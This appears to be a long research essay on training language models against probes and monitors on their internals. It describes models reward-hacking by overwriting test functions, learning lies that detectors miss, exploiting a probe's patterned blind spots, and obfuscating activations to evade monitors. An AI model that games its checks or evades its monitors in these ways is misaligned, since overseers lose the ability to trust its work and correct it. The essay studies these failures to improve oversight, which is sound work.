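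A policy gradient can still change the activations indirectly, since the weights it adjusts also produce them. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a small model stopped giving honest answers during reinforcement learning, but they could still read the truth from its activations using a linear probe that they had fitted beforehand and left out of the reward. They also cite Fel and colleagues, who found that developers can train on a probe's score and still mostly trust the probe afterwards, provided they block the gradient through it.

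*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports a less reassuring result. The researchers penalized a small coding model through its reward whenever a probe flagged an answer. By the end of training, the probe scored the model's activations an average of 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the original model's activations on the same text. This drop came after hacking had become common. It could be a learned response to the penalty, or training on thousands of its own hacks may have changed how the model represents hacking. Either way, the probe became less useful. Several other studies have found that models can learn to evade monitors when trained against them, and that the outcome depends on the kind of monitor and how developers use it.

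### A toxicity probe in two kinds of training

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested fine-tuning with a probe, both with and without a gradient passing through it. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 labelled responses, using the average activation at layer 20.

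One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of responses to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. For each of 10,000 prompts, the original model wrote five responses. Wehner and Fritz used the response with the lowest toxicity score as the better one and the response with the highest as the worse one. The scores came from the text classifier, one probe, or the average of ten probes. The responses were scored before training began, so no gradient passed through the probes.

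The other method was ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments, with the loss L_task + λp(h). This imitates the situation of a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. The probes stayed fixed, and the gradient passed through them to the model.

The table gives the share of toxic responses after training and the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, those held out, and new ones fitted to the trained model. About 22% or 23% of the original model's responses were toxic.

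| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

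The DPO results are the opposite of what one would expect from Mowshowitz's argument. Toxicity was easier for probes to detect after training on a probe's choices than after training on those of the classifier, which used only the text. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to learn a probe's preferences, a model needs to keep the features the probe detects.

The AUC could also have fallen without any change in how the model represents toxicity. The text classifier whose preferences were used in training also decided which test responses counted as toxic. A model trained on those preferences should mostly have stopped writing what the classifier scored as clearly toxic, leaving borderline cases that would be hard for any probe to separate. Using the same classifier for training and testing also gives that classifier an advantage in the toxicity column.

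The numbers are also uncertain, because Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. The difference between 11% and 14% is three responses. If the AUCs come from the same 100 responses, each AUC depends on about a dozen toxic responses, and the gap between 0.770 and 0.926 is about one and a half times its standard error.

In fine-tuning, where the gradient did pass through the probe, the penalty hardly helped. Toxicity rose to 35% with the penalty and 38% without it. In a side test of different ways to combine ten probes, toxicity ranged from 32% to 42% and did not steadily improve as λ rose from 1 to 1,000. The probes used in training lost a little accuracy, which new probes recovered.

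Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless texts together, which leaves their order unchanged. One would expect this from the derivative, since moving every activation back along v is enough to reduce the penalty. AUC depends only on order, so it can stay high even when the probe fails in practice. Suppose a probe gives toxic texts 0.9 and harmless ones 0.3, and raises an alarm above 0.5. If training lowers the scores to 0.4 and 0.1, the AUC is still perfect, but the probe no longer raises an alarm for toxic texts. A developer who can label some new responses can reset the threshold. Labeling is easy for toxicity, which anyone can see in the text, but much harder for deception.

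### Random misses and patterned misses

When selection does the work, the probe's mistakes matter more than how often it makes them. Suppose a hack earns 1, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty for a flagged answer is 1. The probe flags 80% of hacks and never flags honest work. If its misses are random, a hack earns

1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

on average, and honest work pays better. Now suppose the probe misses one recognizable kind of hack and catches all the others. The kinds it catches earn 0, but the kind it misses still earns 1. Both probes would score the same on a test set.

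In Gans's model, training scales an answer's probability in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are hacks at first, and one hack in five is a kind that a patterned probe misses. Let β be the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, so a small β means strong optimization.

| β | Hacks, random misses | Hacks, patterned misses | Answers flagged, patterned misses |
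|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 90% | 0.02% |

When the probe's misses follow a pattern, light training reduces hacking slightly, but harder training makes it nearly universal. The share of answers the probe flags falls with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that figure would think hacking was steadily declining.

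A larger penalty doesn't solve this. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowers the average value of a hack to −7 when misses are random, but leaves the value of the missed kind at 1. Increasing the average reward for honest work does help. If easier tasks raised it from 0.4 to 0.9, only about 6% of answers would be hacks at β = 0.1, instead of 90%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports experiments consistent with both points. More frequent or heavier interventions by monitors suppressed more hacking but also gave the model more training signal for avoiding the monitors, and including easier problems in training could reduce hacking.

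The same researchers tested the effect of random errors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. They compared a probe and a judge model with artificial monitors, which randomly flipped the true labels of some answers. Over ten training runs each, artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved programming ability as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

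Passing the tests earned 3 points and compiling earned 0.5. With the 90% monitor, a hack was worth 0.8 points on average, against about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The 0.8 follows if a caught hack keeps only the points for compiling: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5. By the same arithmetic, a hack would be worth 1.4 points with a 70% monitor, more than an honest attempt, so a monitor that is too weak can still reward hacking even if its errors are random.

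Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments support this kind of payoff comparison. They rewarded a model with b for a claim that nobody checked, such as "this program is correct", and with r for a counterexample that a checker accepted. If the model's counterexamples succeed at rate s, the model should stay honest when s·r is greater than b. They tested this in seven conditions, on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, and no run that started with s·r above b ended with honesty collapsed. But a large reward for counterexamples caused a different error. When s·r was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

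Developers can't use the artificial monitors, which need the true labels. A real probe's misses are never truly random, because the same text always gets the same score from the same model. Switching between several probes during training, as Wehner and Fritz did in fine-tuning, makes misses slightly more random, since one probe may detect what another misses. Their ten probes differed considerably, with an average cosine of 0.25 between their directions. But all ten were trained on one classifier's labels, so they would probably all miss whatever the classifier missed.

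### When lie detectors made models honest

The same arithmetic helps interpret a larger experiment. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a true answer and a false one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie unless a lie detector flags it. The detector was a logistic regression on activations, trained on 5% of the data, with reliable labels. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

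If the detector catches a share d of lies and its misses are random, a lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is less than 1 once d is above a third, so a fairly poor detector should be enough, but in the experiment it wasn't. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% lied 93% of the time, though a lie would have been worth only 0.29 if the detector's misses had been random. The model had evidently learned to favor the lies that the detector missed.

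Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label the training data, and it read only the original model's activations. A reward model then learned from those labels. The trained model therefore couldn't increase its reward by changing its own activations, and selecting among texts was enough to defeat the detector.

Models were more honest when the detector caught more lies and when training imposed a stronger Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from the starting model. A GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its answers. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought the rate of lying down towards zero, and weakening it led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught 90% of lies.

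The third condition was less exploration. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. A GRPO model tries several answers to each question and learns which of them the reward model accepts. A DPO model is trained on only one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes the lies that the reward model accepts.

Two of these conditions are less useful for a developer who wants harm to become more salient to a model. Meta had already trained the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to be honest, so a strong penalty preserved that honesty. A developer trying to create a concern that the model lacks needs the model to move away from its starting point. With less exploration, a model that can't discover clever lies may also fail to discover better honest answers. The dataset doesn't measure how useful an answer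 is, so the results don't show this drawback.

Cundy and Gleave also found that a reward model with more accurate information about the rewards generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Varying the trained model's size from 1 to 8 billion parameters made no clear difference. They recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods that don't explore, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

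A Stanford student project gives minor evidence that selection alone can ruin a very accurate probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a half-billion-parameter model's answers to arithmetic puzzles were correct, and it achieved an AUC of 0.98. They then used the probe's score as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Over 100 steps, the average score rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run from an earlier version of the model, every answer came to use an orderly, step-by-step style that had often accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data.

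The probe worked better when it had less influence. Using it to pick the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. In training, Yeung and Ramaswamy got stable results by using the probe only to choose which answers the model learned from, or by multiplying its score by the result of an exact checker. Neither method gave a statistically clear gain in accuracy over training on the checker alone. Multiplying works because a wrong answer earns at most a tenth of the full reward, however high its probe score, but it requires an exact checker, and none exists for harm. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the collapse to the model's gradient access to the probe. They used a policy gradient, though, so the probe's score entered training only as a number, and no gradients passed through the probe itself.

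They also report that optimization changed the direction itself. Before this training, steering along it had no clear effect on accuracy. Afterwards, steering at one strength gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than steering along a random direction. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only roughly a hundred prompts and results at the other strengths were mixed.

### Reading beliefs without training them

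Byrnes bases his exception on human compassion. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He infers that the brain's reward system reads something inside a person's learned model of the world, much as a probe reads activations. If rewards trained those beliefs directly, people would soon learn not to believe bad news about their friends, but to a large extent they still believe it.

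Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail. A woman whose brother is in hospital revises her view of his condition when the doctor calls, and her distress doesn't affect what the doctor tells her. Desires change through reward. In Byrnes's simplified model, a desire is a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan seems. Reward can then depend on beliefs while training only desires, so it never pushes the beliefs to become unreadable.

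He doesn't extend this defence to today's language models, which have no such division between beliefs and desires. He thinks straightforward training of these models on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to detect any problematic thought. His argument covers any system that turns activations into a numerical reward, even a team of researchers who study each internal state for a week before scoring it.

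Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026. Suppose a model already has two plans for deceiving, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Learning to predict will not create or favor the undetected plan, but if the model happens to try it, a policy gradient will make the model use it more often, and partial rewards could lead the model towards it step by step. Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a probe, because reward can't directly alter the structure of the model's beliefs.

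Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this correction concedes a lot. Their detector read a model that training never changed, which meets Byrnes's condition, yet the trained models still learned to lie undetected. The reward probes that Prasad and colleagues ran on a frozen copy also meet the condition. However, a frozen copy imitates human beliefs poorly in one respect, because it interprets new kinds of text using only what it learned earlier, while a person's beliefs keep improving with experience.

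One reader of the post wondered whether human compassion is robust because understanding other people is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that usefulness keeps the understanding accurate but doesn't keep it connected to the reward. He thinks people often control their attention to avoid setting off strong social reactions, even when they understand perfectly well what others feel. The pedestrian who crosses the road to avoid a beggar may do the same. For this reason, Byrnes doesn't offer the design as a complete solution, and he accepts that it may not work at all.

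Another reader suggested building the division into a neural network with gradient routing, a technique that confines certain updates to chosen weights. A probe-based reward could then train only the weights responsible for desires. The reader acknowledged that nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or how to create them without making the model less capable. The updates might also undermine the probe indirectly.

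A third proposal was to recompute the probe from labelled examples at every training step and let the gradient pass through that computation. If the model shifted its activations, the probe would shift with them. Wehner and Fritz's results give this some support, since probes they retrained after fine-tuning detected toxicity about as well as before. But the reader who made the proposal acknowledged that a linear probe would still miss a distinction the model encoded nonlinearly. The labelled examples would also still determine what the probe tracks, including any emotive wording that accompanied the harm.

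The most basic doubt in the discussion came from a reader who could imagine the brain's reward system tracking where objects are, but not reading beliefs about other people's mental states. If the reader is right, compassion must work some other way, and Byrnes loses the example his argument depends on.

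## Correcting a flawed reward through representations

Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on conversations in which an agent comforts an upset customer. The conversations fit both the rule "relieve the customer's distress" and the rule "say whatever earns a thank-you". If both rules produce the same words, any score computed from those words will also be the same. Inside the model, however, the first rule may depend on a representation of distress and the second on a representation of approval. A developer could then favor the first rule by suppressing the representation of approval during training, without writing a better reward. This is the strongest technical case for shaping representations, because the activations contain information that the training outputs lack.

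### When several rules fit the same data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming examples with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the researchers presented the same insecure code as teaching material. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes emergent misalignment to a correlation in the data. Every example in the original dataset combined a task, writing flawed code, with a persona, a programmer who hides harmful intent. Fine-tuning could not separate the two, so it made the persona more likely on every prompt, including questions about history or personal advice.

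A small linear model illustrates how an intervention could change the outcome. Suppose three internal routes can produce the answers in the training data: the persona, the narrow task, and a workaround that expresses the persona in some other part of the activations. Each route i has a weight wᵢ that starts at zero, and kᵢ measures how much the answer changes when that weight changes. Training minimizes (1 − Σ kᵢwᵢ)². Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its k, so by the end route i supplies this share of the answer:

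kᵢ² / Σ kⱼ²

The table uses k = 3 for the persona, 1 for the narrow task and 0.5 for the workaround. In the last row, the narrow task is harder to learn, so its k is 0.1.

| Training | Persona | Narrow task | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| persona blocked | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| persona blocked, narrow task hard to learn | 0% | 4% | 96% |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. On unrelated questions, where only the persona and the workaround have any effect, the second model behaves much better than the other two.

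In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a general argument from the observation that gradient descent usually takes the easiest path. If a model can do well only by breaking an intervention, the intervention has to withstand every way of breaking it that training can find. If a good solution is available, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar". The second and third rows of the table use the same intervention, but only the second meets this condition.

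Nanda therefore expects such methods to work best for shaping how a model generalizes, for instance by preventing emergent misalignment or reward hacking. He offers modest evidence, saying that concept ablation fine-tuning, which he helped develop, seems to "somewhat work".

### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more ambitious plan called intentional design. In its example, a model trains on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech and learns both arithmetic and talking like a pirate. Goodfire separates the two with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features that researchers can label. For each feature, Goodfire takes the inner product of the feature's direction with the gradient, multiplies it by how active the feature is, and averages the result over the text. Large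 values for the pirate features indicate that training on the example would change how the model uses them. The developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest.

This would spare developers from having to foresee every bad lesson in a dataset, because they could object when they saw the model about to learn one. But someone would still have to decide which lessons are bad. Goodfire suggests that a language model could do this for every training example by following a written constitution, in which case the constitution would be the specification.

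The main technical objection is that researchers can't label everything in a network. If they block the labelled features, the model may learn the same thing through unlabelled ones. Goodfire accepts a version of this objection, saying that if the data require a concept, removing its direction from the gradient will eventually fail because the model will find another way to express it. The company instead tries to work with gradient descent by providing an alternative, and cites concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among its inspirations.

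Another objection came from a commenter on Nanda's essay, who worried that Goodfire would sell such methods to leading AI companies, which would then lose interpretability as an independent test of their models. Nanda doubted that selling the methods was Goodfire's main plan, partly because the AI companies could reproduce the work themselves.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. The developer first finds one or more directions for the concept. If v₁ to vₖ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the method replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with

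h′ = h − Σ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

After training, the developer stops making this change, but its effect on the weights should last. Suppose the next layer multiplies h′ by a matrix W. The gradient for W is g·h′ᵀ, where g is the gradient at that layer's output. Since h′ has no component along v, gradient descent doesn't change Wv, so the layer doesn't learn a new response to the concept. The model can still learn one in other layers or through directions that partly overlap with v.

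The method had limited success in an independent test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied it to three models of one to two billion parameters, each fine-tuned on documents about a single subject, such as cake baking or the approval of a drug. Removing five directions at the middle layer modestly reduced the bias that fine-tuning had left in the models' activations. By Nanda's standard this is a difficult case, because a model can hardly learn such documents without representing their subject.

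Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make two objections to concept ablation. First, the developer has to know which concept to remove, and nobody had predicted emergent misalignment. Second, removing a concept can also remove information the task requires. A model that must find security flaws, for instance, needs some information about what an attacker wants.

Their alternative begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run. For each weight matrix, they find the strongest single pattern in what training changed, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, and then discard the fine-tuned model. They start again from the original one and subtract from every gradient its component along this pattern:

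g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The quantity uᵀWv then stays at its original value, so the model relies on the pattern no more or less than it already did.

With this method, a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code showed no measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell about fivefold. In a third experiment, training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users had shifted a model's politics on unrelated topics, and the method reduced the shift by more than half.

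This is a projection of the kind that Goodfire expects to fail eventually. That warning applies when a model needs the concept to learn from the data. A model can learn to write insecure code without a malicious persona, so the results are compatible with the warning.

The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately if the unwanted factor is consistent across examples, the task is varied, and the link between them is improbable under the original model. In the support chatbot, the strongest new pattern might well be concern for the customer's distress, and the method would then suppress what the developer wanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the pattern to decide whether to remove it, so a developer doesn't have to name the failure before training but still has to recognize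 it afterwards.

### Supplying a concept during fine-tuning

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds the unwanted concept instead. They compute a persona vector, a direction for a trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and add it to the activations throughout fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, reducing the loss requires less change to the weights in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the trait should disappear.

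In the linear model above, a vector that supplies 60% of the answer leaves 40% to learn, so the persona's contribution falls from 88% to 35% and the narrow task's from 10% to 4%. Real training data contain much that a persona vector doesn't supply, so the loss of learning could be smaller. But *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that preventative steering and similar interventions make it harder for a model to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

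Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data designed to teach sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the model's score for that trait to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores of models trained with the strongest steering, measured after the steering was removed.

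| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% |

So the method only partly worked. The data taught the trait directly, which left the models few ways to fit the data without learning it. Steering might work better on data where the trait is incidental.

Steering also changed how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, which Tang and colleagues had not aimed to do. With the hallucination vector, the success rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from over 70% to below 7% in both Qwen models. With the sycophancy vector, it rose from 8% to 12% in Llama. The hallucination data itself had weakened the models' refusals, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a developer who checked only those scores and the targeted trait would have missed these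 changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

A low trait score after training may also depend on the prompts used in the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines a related technique called inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt to elicit the unwanted behaviour during training and then removes that prompt. Some of the resulting models showed no misalignment in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the training data. Two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and further training afterwards, had the same weakness. The study did not test preventative steering, but a developer who uses it has good reason to include cues from the training data in the test prompts.

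### A shortcut direction in the reward

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because a flawed reward reinforces the wrong solution. Wu and Tang (*When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, 2026) trained two small models from 2024, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

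Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds. For about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but with genuine checks that their own programs failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems but rarely succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with lines that just printed a success message, and this behavior soon dominated training.

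The models returned to hacking largely because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama, which got fewer right, went back to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could influence each training step. When they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner.

They then looked for a direction that tracked the cheating. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about programming, and used 60 pairs to compute a difference in means and 20 to check it. In one pair, the first sentence has a worker close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second has the worker fix the problem. They used the same method to make directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. The average shortcut score rose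 as hacking spread during training, and hacks scored clearly higher than other answers. The other two directions tracked hacking less closely and less consistently.

All three concept directions sorted their 20 held-out pairs perfectly, so that check could not identify the useful one. Wu and Tang found it by comparing the directions with the behaviour of models that were already hacking. They built it without examples of cheating code, but they had to know that the failure would be some form of gaming a metric.

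To use the direction in training, they compute a shortcut score s for each answer and standardize it within the group of answers to the same problem, so that z is the number of standard deviations above the group's average. They tried two penalties, which apply only when z is above zero:

- **Additive:** r′ = r − αz
- **Multiplicative:** r′ = r·(1 − ασ(z))

Here r is the original reward, α sets the strength, and σ is the logistic function, as in a logistic-regression probe. GRPO then compares the new rewards within the group. The table gives the results for α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model had write access, and problems solved when it did not.

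| Training | Phi-4-mini hacked | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama hacked | Llama solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| no write access, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

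The multiplicative penalty recovered most of the lost programming ability, though a quarter of Phi-4-mini's answers were still hacks. At α = 2, the penalty is more severe than the "discount" Wu and Tang call it. σ(z) exceeds 0.5 whenever z is above zero, which makes the factor 1 − 2σ(z) negative, so any answer with an above-average shortcut score ends up with a negative reward. At α = 1, a successful hack with z = 1 would keep 0.94 points, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that fails. This probably helps explain why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2.

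The penalties also depend on how common hacking is, because z measures an answer's shortcut score relative to the rest of its group. Suppose a share f of the answers are successful hacks with a shortcut score of 1, and the rest are honest failures with a score of 0. Then z for a hack is √((1 − f)/f).

| Share of hacks | z | Hack's reward, additive | Hack's reward, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
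| 10% | 3.0 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

An honest failure earns 0.5, so the additive penalty stops deterring hacks once they make up about 31% of the group. The multiplicative penalty still deters them in this idealized case. But real scores vary from hack to hack, so in a group made up almost entirely of hacks, many would score below the group average and keep all 3.5 points.

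The same formula takes the reward away from a correct, honest program whose shortcut score is slightly above average. When the models had no write access, the multiplicative penalty left their programming results about the same, at 15.0% for Phi-4-mini and 6.8% for Llama, although one would expect the lost rewards to slow learning.

Wu and Tang write that they read the score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. But a language model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so these activations would be identical for every answer to the same problem. Every z would then be zero, and neither penalty would have any effect. The reported drop in hacking therefore suggests that the experiments used activations that differ between answers, most likely from the answers themselves. Anyone reusing the method should check the code first.

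Training can still use activations on the prompt by comparing the model with its original version instead of comparing answers with each other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty on changes in the model's predictions over the prompt's tokens, which leaves its answers free to change. Across three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, where ordinary training reached up to 100%. The method requires no examples of hacking and no shortcut direction, but the original model must already interpret the task well.

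### Why a less accurate probe might work better

Wu and Tang adapted their programming environment from *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking by the LessWrong contributor ariaw and colleagues. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked 79% of the time in the test. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but also wrote its own test function.

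The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged answer, while screening leaves the answer out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about zero, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Screening left a hacking rate of 0.9%. It removed the hacks but kept correct answers that also overwrote the tests, so the models overwrote the tests increasingly often.

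Surprisingly, the penalty worked better with a linear probe of about 80% accuracy than with a monitor artificially degraded to 90% accuracy. With the probe, there was no hacking in any of three runs. With the degraded monitor, one of three runs failed, and hacking averaged 15%. ariaw and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking.

A simpler explanation is that the probe's errors were almost all false alarms. Each run produced 51,200 answers, and under the probe penalty at most three of them were hacks, so an accuracy of 80% must mean that the probe wrongly flagged about one honest answer in five. We can infer almost nothing from that figure about how many hacks the probe would miss. False alarms slow learning but don't reward hacking, whereas the 90% monitor also misses one hack in ten, which is enough to make a hack earn more reward on average than an honest failure.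 Results with a judge model fit this explanation. The judge was only about 50% accurate but caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, and a penalty based on it still protected against hacking, though it considerably reduced programming ability.

The probe's advantage comes from a single run, so it could also be due to chance and may not hold in general. ariaw and colleagues saw large differences between runs of the same set-up and warn that looking at only one would often have misled them.

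The failed run with the 90% monitor also shows what can happen when honest work earns little. Most honest programs failed and earned 0.5. The monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of all answers were hacks. ariaw and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below the 0.5 for an honest failure, but it would also punish wrongly flagged answers more. A support chatbot could be in the same position if its reward rose with the length of a conversation, since a customer whose problem is solved stops writing. Penalizing manipulation would reduce its incentive to keep the customer talking, but solving the problem would still earn little.

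The probe also required detailed knowledge of the failure. The researchers trained it on hacks by models that had already learned to exploit three different loopholes, and varied the name of the test function so that the probe would not just detect the name. A developer who feared a new kind of harm would have no such examples. Wu and Tang's sentence pairs require less knowledge, since they describe the type of failure instead of supplying examples of it, but whoever writes them still has to know the type.

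Even with this preparation, some models may have learned to evade their monitors. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. In one run with the judge, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. In a run with the probe, programs written later in training contained more comments that misdescribed the code. There were too few such runs to establish that the monitors caused these changes.

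## Checking the result with measures kept out of training

ariaw and colleagues could count hacks reliably because a program that overwrites its own tests does so in plain code. A developer who has trained a model to notice harm has nothing so definite to count. Suppose the support chatbot's distress probe now gives a high reading whenever a customer is upset. Training raised that reading directly, so it would be high whether the model had come to perceive distress better or had only learned to produce the reading. The developer needs another measure. Somebody has to decide which conversations it covers, what counts as perceiving each of them rightly, and how many errors are acceptable. A developer who avoided writing an objective at the start therefore has to write something very similar at the end.

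### Testing for a property and training for it

A test kept out of training can be cruder than a training objective, because training doesn't push the model to exploit the test's faults. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) illustrates this with a search for a French speaker. If you look for someone who can translate an English phrase into French, the first person to succeed will probably speak French. But suppose you put up a poster promising £1,000,000 to the first person who asks you for it in French. The next passer-by, who speaks no French, gets ChatGPT to translate the request and takes the money.

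*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, summarizes MacDermott's numerical example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but training against it can easily produce misaligned models that pass. If the developer adds the test to the loss, nearly every model passes and about 10% are aligned, as before. If the developer leaves the test out of training and discards the models that fail, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so half of the remaining models are aligned.

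However, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs five or six training runs on average to get one that passes. A weak test also achieves little when good models are rare. MacDermott considers a case where 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others. By Bayes' rule, only about 2% of the models that pass are then aligned.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of passing models that are aligned from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's. If half of the misaligned models that passed the first test also pass the second, the share rises only to 64%, and if all of them do, the second test is useless.

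*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to dividing measures neatly into those for training and those for testing. An ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for alignment. Some proxies are more useful in training than when kept for testing, while for others the reverse is true. The choice affects how well the developer can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost.

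### The dispute over internals

Of the measures that might be kept out of training, the model's activations are the most disputed. The argument for keeping them out depends on the order in which a model produces its activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its answer. Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's essay, pointed out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, which come earlier. If the developer trains on the activations and bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing earlier to check. In Schoen's words, "the obvious possibility is that now you've just got obfuscated internals".

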